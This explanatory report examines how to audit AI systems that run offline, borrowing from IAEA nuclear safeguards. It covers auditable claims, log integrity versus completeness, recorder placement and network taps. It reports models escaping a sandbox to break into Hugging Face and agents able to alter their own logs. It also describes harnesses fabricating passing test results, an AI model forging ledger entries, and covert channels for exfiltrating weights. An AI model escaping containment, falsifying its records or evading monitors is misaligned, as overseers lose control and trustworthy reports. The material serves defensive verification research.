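# Verifying the Behavior of AI Systems That Run Offline: Lessons from Nuclear Safeguards

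## Disconnected AI systems and how nuclear inspectors work

A disconnected deployment is an AI system that runs with no network path to its developer or to any outside monitor. It may run on a government's classified network, on a server in a locked room, or in a vehicle that soldiers drive to the front. The people who run it can watch it work, but anyone else has to find out later from the behavioral record, which is the stored account of what the system received, produced and did.

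This record normally sits on a machine belonging to the party with the most reason to change it, so an outsider who arrives weeks later needs some basis for trusting it. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for more than sixty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) leaves cameras, seals and radiation sensors inside plants that the inspected country controls, and its inspectors come back later to see what the instruments recorded.

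### Where AI already runs offline

The clearest cases are in government. In June 2026 the software company Palantir and the chipmaker NVIDIA announced a system for US agencies that runs on air-gapped computers, meaning computers with no connection to unsecured outside networks. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies can run customised versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on their own machines, train them on their own data, and keep the resulting weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These details come from the companies' announcement, so they are evidence that agencies can buy such a system, but not of how many have.

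The offer lets agencies keep refining a model in-house with feedback from live operations. This matters a good deal for auditing, because after a few months the developer may never have seen the version that is running. Palantir also advertises "full auditability", which presumably helps an agency monitor its own staff, but an outsider who suspects the agency itself would need something more.

The IAEA also has an offline model. Its yearly report to member states, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), describes a chatbot for administrative work that the agency's inspection department runs on the premises to keep its data private.

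Military field hardware is harder to classify as connected or disconnected. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) describes a US Air Force push to bring AI to the "tactical edge", meaning units close to the fighting. Some of that equipment will have a working data link and some probably won't, and an enemy may jam a link that was working hours earlier. A military system can therefore lose and regain its connection without anyone deciding that it should. Secrecy is another barrier to verification. Collins cites Ron Wilcom of the firm Clarity Business Solutions, who recommends keeping both models and prompts inside the secure enclave so that sensitive information does not leave it. Prompts are a large part of any behavioral record, so such a rule would keep the record inside the enclave too.

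Anyone can also download the weights of an open model and run it on a private machine at home or in an office, and the developer will often not know that the copy exists. Mitchell adds that NVIDIA cites industry research in which about two-thirds of companies already use open models. It is unclear how many of them run those models without any outside connection, and a good share probably rent cloud servers, but a company that wants to run them offline can do so.

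Operators may want to isolate AI systems for safety as well as secrecy. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a sandbox, a restricted environment for testing, and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI later raised the number of compromised services to four. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, said that a sandbox no longer suffices and that such tests need a "true air gap", because the models will look for weaknesses that let them move to the next layer. Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl said that developers should "definitely" consider an air gap.

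Both men work for firms that sell security, but their argument holds regardless of who makes it. Software restrictions on a network failed to stop a persistent model, and physically disconnecting the machine removes the network path those restrictions were meant to block. If regulators come to agree, some of the most capable models will run part of the time where no outsider can monitor them.

### What the developer loses when the link goes

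A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, which receive the customer's text and send back the answer. Because the developer runs the servers and sees the traffic, it has four kinds of control, each of which weakens or disappears when the model runs offline.

- The developer can log every request and reply as it happens. Offline, the only log is the one on the operator's machine.
- It can run misuse filters, programs that screen the traffic for things like requests for malware. A developer can ship a filter along with an offline model, but the operator can switch it off, and the developer won't find out.
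- It can update the model for every customer at once, for instance after somebody discovers a dangerous flaw. Offline, somebody has to carry the new version in on a disk, and the operator decides whether to install it.
- It can suspend an account, and the use stops. Weights on a disk in someone else's building have no account to suspend. An expiry date in the software helps a little, though it depends on a clock that the operator sets.

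Losing the log probably matters most, because the other controls depend on knowing what is going on. For example, a developer who never learns of an abuse has no reason to suspend the user responsible.

A trustworthy record that is read later can't interrupt misuse in progress, but it can make later discovery likely, which gives the operator a reason to behave in the meantime. Nuclear safeguards work on the same principle. The IAEA states that their aim is to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse of nuclear material or technology early. How soon misuse must be detected depends on how much harm the system could do before the next inspection. For a very capable AI agent, a gap of some months might be far too long.

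### Operator, developer and auditor

The operator is whoever runs the machine and has physical access to it. It may have used the system in a way that its licence or the law forbids, retrained the model after promising not to, or had an accident that it would rather not report. It may also have done nothing wrong but be reluctant to hand over the log because it is full of classified documents or customers' data. These cases look much alike from the outside, since guilty and merely careful operators will both resist. A dishonest operator would most like to learn which log entries someone will check.

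The developer trained the model and supplied it to the operator. It wants to know how the model behaves out of its sight, including whether the operator has kept to the licence. But the developer also has secrets to protect, because the weights are valuable (unless it has published them) and a record full of the model's mistakes is bad for sales. So it would be unwise to treat the developer as a neutral witness against the operator, especially if it also wrote the logging software.

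The last party is the auditor, an outsider that examines the record later and was not present when the machine made it. In principle, the auditor wants to learn only whether the operator's account of the system is true. Operators will doubt that its interest is so limited, with some reason, because an auditor that reads everything could pass secrets to a competitor or another government. The auditor also has to withhold its plans for what to check and any secret keys inside its equipment.

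Real cases don't always involve three separate parties. When a company tests its own model behind an air gap, it is both developer and operator, so only an outside auditor can be independent. An agency that keeps retraining a model it bought also becomes partly a developer.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency carried out its first field inspection in 1962 (IAEA, 2022). The main legal basis for safeguards is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. Under Article III.1, each member state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all its source and fissionable material in peaceful use, solely to verify that it keeps its promise not to turn that material into weapons.

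A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where, and submits the designs of its facilities. Inspectors then compare the designs with the actual buildings. According to a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), this step tests whether the state's information is correct and complete, and whether anyone has misused the facility. Inspectors also measure material and take samples for laboratories to analyze. Between visits, they rely on containment and surveillance, which means devices such as seals, enclosures, cameras and sensors that show whether anyone moved or opened something. At the next inspection, they compare what the instruments recorded with what the state declared.

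*Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) gives an example in which that comparison is simple arithmetic. The operator of a research reactor declares how the reactor is running. An IAEA device measures the temperature and flow of the water in the cooling circuit, and inspectors can use those measurements to calculate how much power the reactor produced. A result above the declared level could mean that the reactor has made unreported plutonium.

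If the chain of authentic information is unbroken between visits, inspectors have what they call continuity of knowledge and don't need to verify everything again. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA relied on its instruments to maintain that continuity at sites that inspectors had trouble reaching, particularly in Ukraine.

The IAEA's conclusions about a state depend on how much the agency can see. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 92, it concluded this only of *declared* material, which leaves open whether those states had undeclared material. Similarly, showing that a behavioral record has integrity (nobody has altered, removed or reordered the entries) does not show that it is complete (the entries cover everything they should).

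At the end of 2024 the IAEA had 1,359 cameras in operation or ready for use at 231 facilities in 33 states, and it shared another 411 that belonged to state or regional authorities. It also had 180 unattended monitoring systems, which combine radiation detectors with other sensors, at 64 facilities or regional offices in 26 states. During the year it verified about 25,800 seals and containment systems. The agency has far fewer inspectors, and in October 2022 it put the core group it regularly deploys at about 275. In 2024 its verification work took 14,777 days in the field across 1,388 facilities and other locations, an average of fewer than eleven days per location. For most of the year, the agency's knowledge of a typical site therefore comes from instruments or from the state.

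By the end of 2024, the agency could collect data remotely from some of those instruments, at 167 facilities. A disconnected AI system is more like the sites where the data stay until an inspector comes to review them.

### How far the comparison goes

Nuclear safeguards are a useful model because they have to work even when a government is trying to defeat them. The treaty obliges a state, so the party under suspicion is a government, and the facility's operator works under that government's jurisdiction. Designers of cameras and seals for the IAEA have to assume that the people who might tamper with a device own the building, control the power supply, can call on a national laboratory, and will have the device to themselves for weeks. An auditor of a disconnected AI system can't rely on the usual assumption in computer security that the machine's owner wants an accurate log and the attacker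 is someone else, especially when the operator is a government agency.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* raises a serious objection to the comparison with nuclear inspection, using a Cold War case. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, whose first stage was identical. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. A model's weights and code give off no comparable signal, and an outsider can't measure them to find out whether the model will escalate a conflict or disobey an order.

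This seems right as an objection to predicting a model's behavior. Auditing a behavioral record is easier, because the auditor only has to establish what the system did, and a device can capture definite events such as the text that went in or the command that ran. Part of the objection still applies, because faking a missile's neutron emissions takes physical work, whereas writing a false log entry takes almost no effort. Auditors can therefore learn from safeguards how to protect an instrument and its data from a hostile host, but safeguards don't provide a physical quantity to measure.

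Unlike plutonium, which can't interfere with the camera above the storage pond, a model that can run commands may be able to alter its own log. After the Hugging Face break-in, it would be rash to assume that this will never happen. Even an honest operator could then hand over a false record.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case, an isolated server runs one language-model agent, a program in which a text-generating model chooses steps, such as reading a file or running a command, and carries them out with software tools. The agent takes 20,000 actions a day, roughly one every four seconds, and each action comes with about 20 kB of text. An auditor visits every 90 days, so 1.8 million actions and about 36 GB of text accumulate between visits.

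These 36 GB fit on a cheap memory stick, but an auditor who spent one minute on each action, eight hours a day, would need 3,750 working days to review a single interval.

Inspectors already handle counts of this size. IAEA cameras take pictures at set intervals, which Fournier reports range from one second to ten minutes or more. A camera set to four seconds would produce about 1.9 million images in the same 90 days. Motion-detection software selects images for review, and the IAEA has authorized deep-learning image analysis at seven facilities in Canada to cut review time further. This sorting is feasible because most pictures of a storage hall look just like the one before. But an AI agent's actions vary constantly, and a forbidden one may look no more unusual than the rest.

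## What a record can and cannot prove

Even an auditor who read all 1.8 million actions couldn't decide whether the agent "behaved well", because the phrase doesn't specify a rule, a period, or whose log counts as evidence. The auditor has to start from a claim that obtainable records could settle.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that this requirement does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

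### Making a claim auditable

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an AI agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy, including which version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The parties have to fix all four before anyone reads a record. Otherwise, an operator who finds an awkward week in the log could change the period to exclude it. The idea comes from professional auditing, where the international standard ISAE 3000 requires practitioners to check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job.

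In the paper's invented example, a firm says "a person approves every external email". The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March met version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to first approve a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does). This claim is narrower than the firm's because it excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch. Some narrowing is probably unavoidable, but it tempts operators to advertise the broad claim and submit the narrow one for audit.

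The auditor needs to know who writes each record because that determines who could have falsified it. The kind of record also matters. A configuration file shows what an agent was able to do, but only a record of the run shows what it did. An operator with a secret server may well offer its settings instead of its logs because settings reveal less, but the auditor can't use them to check a claim about what the agent did in a given month.

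### Three verdicts

Zhao and colleagues allow three outcomes for a claim that every action met a policy:

- *Contradicted* means the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy.
- *Supported* means there is evidence that the records captured every such action, and each one complied.
- *Undecidable* covers everything else, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

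In the email example, the agent's log lists no permission for one message, and the firm lost the permission server's log for that hour during a storage migration. The auditor can't tell whether anyone approved the email, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor instead marks the verdict on that email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) treats each statement about a log as true, false or unknown, because logs are often incomplete in practice. *Operational Identity* (2026), which proposes a similar three-way verdict for a different kind of audit, warns that privacy, security and trade-secret restrictions frequently produce an indeterminate result. The danger is that auditors will count such results as passes, which would make a system that nobody could examine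 look compliant. Indeterminate results will be common on classified networks. An agency can have excellent reasons for withholding its prompts, but a claim that depends on those prompts is still undecidable.

### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Cryptography can greatly improve a log's integrity. *Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework that Zhao and colleagues extend, grades that integrity on four levels. At the first level, anyone can edit entries unnoticed. At the second, the log only accepts additions. At the third, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, and at the fourth, the log has digital signatures that outsiders can check. Only two of the approaches the paper surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Even a log at the fourth level may be incomplete.

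The proof compares two possible histories of the same 90 days. In the clean history, the agent takes 1.8 million allowed actions, and the harness (the software that calls the model, runs its tools and usually writes its log) records and signs every one. In the dirty history, the agent takes the same actions plus one that breaks the policy, which the harness never logs. The auditor receives the same file either way, with the same hashes and valid signatures.

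Zhao and colleagues call a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The clean and dirty histories produce identical logs, so a rule that uses only the log gives the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the dirty history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the clean one, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

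The same argument applies to any log that the audited party writes alone, because that party could always have left something out. A sound rule that uses only such logs can therefore never return "supported". Stronger signatures don't help, since the omission happens before there is anything to sign. A checkpoint, which is a hash of the record so far held by someone the operator does not control, doesn't help either. It exposes later changes to the entries that the operator submitted, but it can't reveal an action that was left out of them. The same limit appeared in an experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, where a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

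Numbering the entries reveals a skipped action only if something other than the harness assigns the numbers, because a harness that skips an action can also skip giving it a number. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed recording design for systems of several agents, gives this job to separate witness programs at five points, including every model call, tool use and memory write. An omission at one of those points then leaves a gap in the numbering, but the gaps can't reveal actions that take a route no witness watches.

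### Why one violation is enough

A single well-documented violation can disprove a claim about millions of actions. In the email example, the agent sends an attachment to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, logs the delivery. The permission server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no permission for that email. These two logs contradict the March claim even if half of the other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in March to a permission.

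Proving a contradiction also requires some completeness in the record when the violation is the absence of something. Neither the press email nor the email from the lost hour has a recorded permission, and the verdicts differ only because the server's log is complete for the press email and has a gap during the lost hour.

This asymmetry gives a guilty operator a reason to lose records, because "undecidable" is a better result than "contradicted". Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is inconclusive. Nuclear inspectors put at least some of it on the inspected state. The IAEA's list of possible anomalies includes any denial of access to which it is entitled, and any failure to reach a safeguards objective in a state, "regardless of the reason". An anomaly requires an explanation, but it is not a finding that the state diverted material. AI auditors could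 treat repeated undecidable verdicts the same way.

### When the second writer is wrong

These proofs depend on fairly strong assumptions. They assume that the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. They also assume that an independent writer, such as the mail gateway, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party can't alter or forge those records. Finally, they assume that an approval logged for a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

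If the second writer (the recorder outside the audited party's control) is inaccurate, the auditor can end up supporting a false claim or contradicting a true one. A gateway that drops entries can hide a violation. One that logs events that never happened, or attributes someone else's email to the agent, can make a true claim look false. A permission log with an unnoticed gap can do the same. A record can also be too vague to resolve a discrepancy. In another variant of the email case, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three. A person may have used the same account, so the gateway's record doesn't show who sent the fourth.

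Independent records are much harder to get in a disconnected deployment. In the email example, the IT department supplies the gateway's log and an identity team supplies the permission log. These logs are independent if the auditor suspects only the team running the agent. If the auditor suspects the operator as a whole, neither log is independent, because the operator controls both groups.

The assumption that nobody invents entries also looks optimistic, since an operator could pad its log with made-up harmless actions. Checking each record against the other addresses much of this problem, because an action that appears only in the operator's log is also suspicious.

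Zhao and colleagues have not tried the method on a running agent. They suggest a test in which researchers plant violations, delete records, re-sign the shortened log and count the correct verdicts. The impossibility proof doesn't depend on such a test, but without one it is hard to know how reliably auditors would reach the right verdict in practice.

### Correctness and completeness in safeguards

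Safeguards similarly distinguish the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness. Laura Rockwood explains in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that checking correctness means verifying that the state has not diverted the material it declared, while checking completeness means verifying that it has no undeclared material or activities. Correctness requires more than integrity, because an intact log entry may have been false when the harness wrote it.

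For about twenty years, until Iraq's secret weapons program came to light in 1991, inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) describes the system before Iraq as reliable for declared material but limited in its ability to check whether a state had declared all its material. It attributes this limit to practical rather than legal constraints. Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013, adds that the drafters of the standard safeguards agreement had rejected a proposal to confine inspections to material that the state reported.

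Inspectors can look for signs of undeclared activities, and a thorough search that finds none is evidence that a state has no such activities. It is not proof. Some states have objected that nobody can prove a negative, and Hans Blix, the agency's director general at the time of the reforms, accepted that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance. Rockwood gives the example of Iraq in 2003, where the agency looked for signs of a revived weapons program, found none and turned out to be right.

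The IAEA's stronger conclusion for 75 states, which covered all their nuclear material, rests on this kind of search. To reach it, the agency must find "no indications" of diversion or undeclared activity. Zhao and colleagues set a higher bar for "supported", and under their rule many of those states might well count as undecidable. An AI auditor could reasonably report "we searched and found no sign of a violation", as long as nobody presents that as proof that every action complied.

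The IAEA can also compare one state's records with another's. When nuclear material crosses a border, one state reports the shipment and the other reports the receipt. Twice a year the IAEA sends states a list of transfers it could not match. It ignores very small amounts, which for plutonium means less than about 16 grams. To hide a shipment from this check, a state would usually need a foreign government to falsify its report as well. An isolated server has no counterpart that keeps matching records, so an auditor cannot make this comparison.

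Sometimes the IAEA declines to reach a conclusion. For 2024, it drew none for 15 states still under an outdated version of an agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material. That version suspends, among other things, the state's duty to provide an initial report on all its nuclear material, so inspectors lack a starting inventory. In June 2026, the EU told the agency's board that it noted "with grave concern" the lack of any conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

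*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the idea of completeness to AI. States or companies would declare their large computing clusters and how they use them, and inspectors would check for undeclared clusters and uses. Similarly, a single server's record would not show an unlogged copy of the model on another machine.

### A worked claim about case files

Suppose the operator of the isolated server says that "the agent never sent case files outside its assigned folder". This claim is hard to check because the auditor has to identify what counts as a case file. If the agent compresses or summarizes a file, the hash changes, and the auditor may not recognize the contents. A stricter rule based only on where data goes is easier to check.

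| Element | Entry for one 90-day interval |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Folder rule, version 1: the agent may not write, copy or send any data to a location outside the folder, whatever the data contains |
| Actions and period | Every write, copy and transfer by the agent, from the start of day 1 to the end of day 90 |
| Records and writers | Action log, written by the harness and supplied by the operator; transfer log, written by a recorder that the operator does not control and that covers every storage and network connection the agent can reach |
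| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish one transfer by the agent to a place outside the folder; supported if the transfer log covers every connection for all 90 days and all the agent's transfers stayed inside; otherwise undecidable |

If no data left the folder through the agent, no case files did either, so a record that supports the strict rule also supports the original statement. The auditor learns less from a record that contradicts the strict rule, because the agent may only have written a harmless temporary file outside the folder.

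Suppose the action log lists 40,000 transfers, all inside the folder, and its signatures are valid. The claim is still undecidable without the transfer log. If the transfer log covers the whole interval and lists the same 40,000 transfers, the auditor can support the claim. If it lists one more, to a USB drive, and ties that transfer to the agent, it contradicts the claim.

Now suppose the recorder lost power for six hours on day 41, when the agent would have taken about 5,000 actions. The transfer log still covers 99.7% of the 90 days, but the claim about the whole period is undecidable unless another independent record fills the gap. The auditor could support a claim about the remaining time, though the parties should agree in advance how to handle outages so that the operator can't choose which hours to drop. A proven violation on day 12 would still contradict the original claim.

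### What perfect records leave open

Even if both logs are complete and accurate, and the agent did copy a file to the USB drive, they may not show why. The agent may have misread an instruction, or someone may have wanted the file out and worded a request so that the copy would look like an accident. Any reasoning that the model wrote down is useful evidence, but it comes from the system under examination. Similarly, when the IAEA analyzes the routes by which a state could acquire weapons material, it does not judge whether the state intends to follow them.

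Records of approval have a similar limit. A valid permission shows that the account's holder approved a certain file for a certain recipient, but not that the person opened or understood it. According to Zhao and colleagues, asking a person to approve each action separately may make this worse because it can encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting whatever the machine proposes. They prefer one approval for a clearly defined batch, which an auditor can still check. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes evidence records for changes to public registries, each listing the claims it supports and those it does not. An approval log could usefully list the claims it does not support, too.

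Some rules also require judgment to apply. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a policy that the agent "discloses no identifying information". Two honest reviewers could disagree about the same message, since a job title and a village name might identify someone only to the neighbors. An operator can replace such a rule with a mechanical one, like a ban on sending any name from a fixed list, but the audit then covers only those names.

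## Where the recorder sits and who writes the record

The auditor of the isolated server needs a transfer log that the operator does not write, so someone must install a recorder in the operator's building, connect it in the right place and leave it there for 90 days. The IAEA routinely does this with radiation detectors and cameras.

### How an unattended monitoring system works

An unattended monitoring system takes measurements continuously with no inspector present. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes the main designs, and the figures here come from that edition.

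Each system starts with a sensor at a point that nuclear material has to pass. Between a reactor and its storage pond, for example, several units measure neutrons and gamma rays in turn, and their combined readings show whether the passing object is fresh fuel, spent fuel or something else. At CANDU reactors, a Canadian design that refuels while running, one instrument counts fuel bundles leaving by the normal route, and a simpler one detects only whether any irradiated fuel left through another port.

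Cameras also need a trigger. Inspectors can set a timer to an interval much shorter than the time it would take to remove an item, so that at least two pictures show the move and its direction. Alternatively, a change in the scene or a signal from another sensor can trigger the camera. In one system for plutonium canisters, neutrons from a canister trigger a camera that photographs the canister's identification number.

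A radiation sensor sends its readings to an industrial computer in a tamper-indicating cabinet, with backup power for short outages. A portable camera called ALIP runs for up to 100 days without mains power and stores up to 150,000 images on a 2 GB card, depending on compression. Each image takes up roughly 13 kB, somewhat less than one action by the agent in the running example. Spread over 100 days, 150,000 images is one every 58 seconds. A timer set to four seconds would fill the card in a week, so the trigger, battery and storage have to match.

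Some systems also report their own condition. One monitor used at enrichment plants sends a status message twice a day, and sends an alarm if it has a fault or can't confirm that the uranium is low-enriched. An instrument without a link can only save such messages for the next visit, so it may be broken for months before anyone finds out. To catch early failures, the IAEA runs each system at its headquarters with simulated signals for at least 90 days before installing it, because 90 days is a typical gap between visits.

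Inspectors collect the data remotely or by hand. A server called SDIS, which handles up to six cameras and has about 48 hours of backup power, can transmit images to headquarters or save them on a removable disk that an inspector carries to a review station. One battery-powered neutron detector runs for more than eight weeks, and inspectors usually swap the whole unit for a recharged one.

The IAEA sometimes shares instruments that the operator owns. In one processing area, the operator owns a network of 142 neutron detectors that tracks plutonium powder, and the agency shares it, with added measures to authenticate the data. AI auditors will be similarly tempted to share the operator's log, because one usually exists already.

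### Five places to record an agent

A recorder for an AI agent also needs to sit at a point that the activity must pass through, and the agent's basic loop has several candidates. In the loop described by *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), the harness assembles a prompt from instructions, memory and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns text that may contain a tool call. If it does, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches a step limit. The paper compares the harness to the kernel of an operating system because both control what an untrusted actor can reach.

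The harness handles every message in this loop, so its log can be the most detailed record available, and can include retries and error messages that never leave the program. But the log contains only what the harness's code writes down, and it misses whatever a tool does after the harness starts it. Anyone who can change the harness or its files can also change the log. That means the operator, the developer if it wrote the harness, and perhaps the agent itself, since Pirch and colleagues studied agents that can modify their own code.

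A proxy is a program that sits between the harness and the model, passes messages between them, and keeps a copy. It captures the exact text that enters and leaves the model, including replies that the harness throws away. It can't show whether a tool call ran or whether the harness gave the model the true result. It also misses the last tool output of a run if the harness never sends it to the model. If the proxy runs on the operator's server, an administrator there can edit its files, so it guards against a faulty harness but not against the operator.

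A tool gateway is a separate program or machine with sole access to files, networks and devices, so every tool call must go through it. It records what the agent did, including the command, the destination and the exit code (the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded). This record can be too coarse, since one call to run a script can change thousands of files. The gateway doesn't record the model's reasoning or anything that bypasses it, such as activity through a USB port on the harness's machine. For ports that nobody should use, a yes-or-no sensor like the one at CANDU reactors might be enough.

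An operator that runs the gateway can alter its log, and so can the agent if the gateway is poorly separated from it. In the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who took over one could presumably take over the other.

A network tap copies the signals on a cable. Software on the server can't edit that copy, which is the tap's main advantage over a proxy. But a tap misses everything that stays inside a machine, can't read encrypted traffic without the keys, and doesn't show which program or person sent the data. The operator could also unplug it or run a second cable around it.

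Measurements can also extend to the processors and their memory. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests memory challenges as an optional addition to network taps. A device requests randomly chosen pieces of data that the operator says are in memory and times the server's response. Working memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while even a very fast solid-state disk takes a few microseconds, so a slow response suggests that the data was stored elsewhere. The device can also fill all the memory with random data first, to show that there is no room left for anything undeclared.

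Neither test shows what an agent did. An operator might move the right data into memory just before a challenge, though an unpredictable challenge that fills the memory should prevent this. The probe generally has to sit close to the memory it tests. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

### What happened when researchers falsified the record

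*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding agents, provides the best evidence on how much the writer of the record matters. It began with the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record. Three kept a log that only accepts additions, and the other thirteen kept nothing an outsider could check. A language model made these judgments and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard.

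This study appears to be the source of the experiment with 28 planted falsehoods that Zhao and colleagues cite. The team gave one harness, aider, a hash chain over its own record. The chain verified in all 28 runs, even though the harness left out a reply from the model in 14 of them and, in the other 14, added a paragraph the model never wrote, stating that every test had passed.

Records can also lose content when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Mainly for this reason and one other, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records of one set of runs, and nothing in those records indicated the gaps.

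Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues took 115 records, made one careful change to a copy of each, and asked three AI models and twenty people whether someone had altered the record they were reading. Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall, flagging 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. The people, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

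The models were much better at explaining what had gone wrong in a run, and identified the software fault in up to 91% of cases. They also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words. Today's stronger models may notice more, but no reader can detect a change that leaves no trace in the record.

Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness. A proxy recorded the traffic with the model, and a second set of sensors recorded each program that started, its exit code and each file that changed. Software then checked the harness's record against the ledger for omissions (events in the ledger but missing from the record) and for fabrications or rewrites (entries in the record with no match in the ledger).

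In the hardest fair test, the team fixed all the rules before the runs began and used a model from another vendor. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It did report missing tool calls in 15 of the 84, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. Fixing the rules beforehand mattered because, in an earlier test on 115 pairs, the exemptions chosen in advance had left 37 of the unaltered records flagged, and the team reduced this to one only by adding exemptions after reading the records.

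The team also let an AI model attack the system. The model had access to the rules and the ledger, and it tried to add one false entry to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, while all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in a second round but caused a few false alarms on one harness.

A further experiment shows why the ledger needs to record tools as well as model traffic. A modified harness changed failed software test results to passes before they reached the model or the record, so the model side of the ledger also contained the false results. The exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred and caused no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

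These results support a second writer quite strongly, but they come from a sandbox where the operator was assumed to be honest and the harness was the suspect. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched. In a disconnected deployment, no provider has a copy. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that without one, the ledger is only a consistency check under the operator's control. To do better, the auditor has to put the ledger in a device that the operator can't open or rewrite without being detected.

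The runs were also short, at most seven minutes each, and 90 days contain about 18,500 periods of that length. Two harnesses added later brought the total to 140 unaltered records without a false alarm, but that result is still statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, the auditor of the isolated server could face nearly 400 false alarms per visit. The real number may be far lower, but it would take a test lasting weeks to show that.

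### Network taps for data centres

Two designs from 2026 put the second writer on the network cable. Both are for treaties between rival governments, where the auditor wants to know whether a data centre ran undeclared work and the operator fears that the auditor will use the equipment to steal its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) places a device at the boundary of the data centre, just inside the point where incoming traffic is decrypted. All traffic in and out has to pass through it.

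The device computes a hash of the content of each group of network packets and sends only the hashes to the auditor. The operator keeps the full text and must later produce whatever matches a hash that the auditor picks. The device also removes ways to hide secret messages by overwriting free fields in the packet headers with random numbers and releasing packets on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal through their timing.

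Neither side has to trust the other's chips. An optical splitter, little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the auditor. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving. For the random numbers, each side commits to its own before revealing them, and the device combines the two sets so that neither side can choose the result.

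The auditor could still recover short messages from their hashes. If a packet contained one token (a word or piece of a word) in a standard wrapper, the auditor could try all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which hash matched. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

Some secret channels remain. A model's output can vary slightly between identical runs, and an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token in that variation. For a cluster of 200,000 processors at full load, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst-case estimate, and making the computation more exactly repeatable would lower it. The device also can't stop secret work inside the data centre, only make it harder to get the results out.

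Cankaya's system overview builds on this device and simplifies the recording further. Its taps would use fixed circuits that hash the traffic without interpreting it. A single hash might then cover the end of one file and the start of another, so the operator can add a list of which hashes belong to which object. Both sides timestamp the hashes on receipt, since a timestamp from the tap could carry a hidden message. A separate system checks the captured data later.

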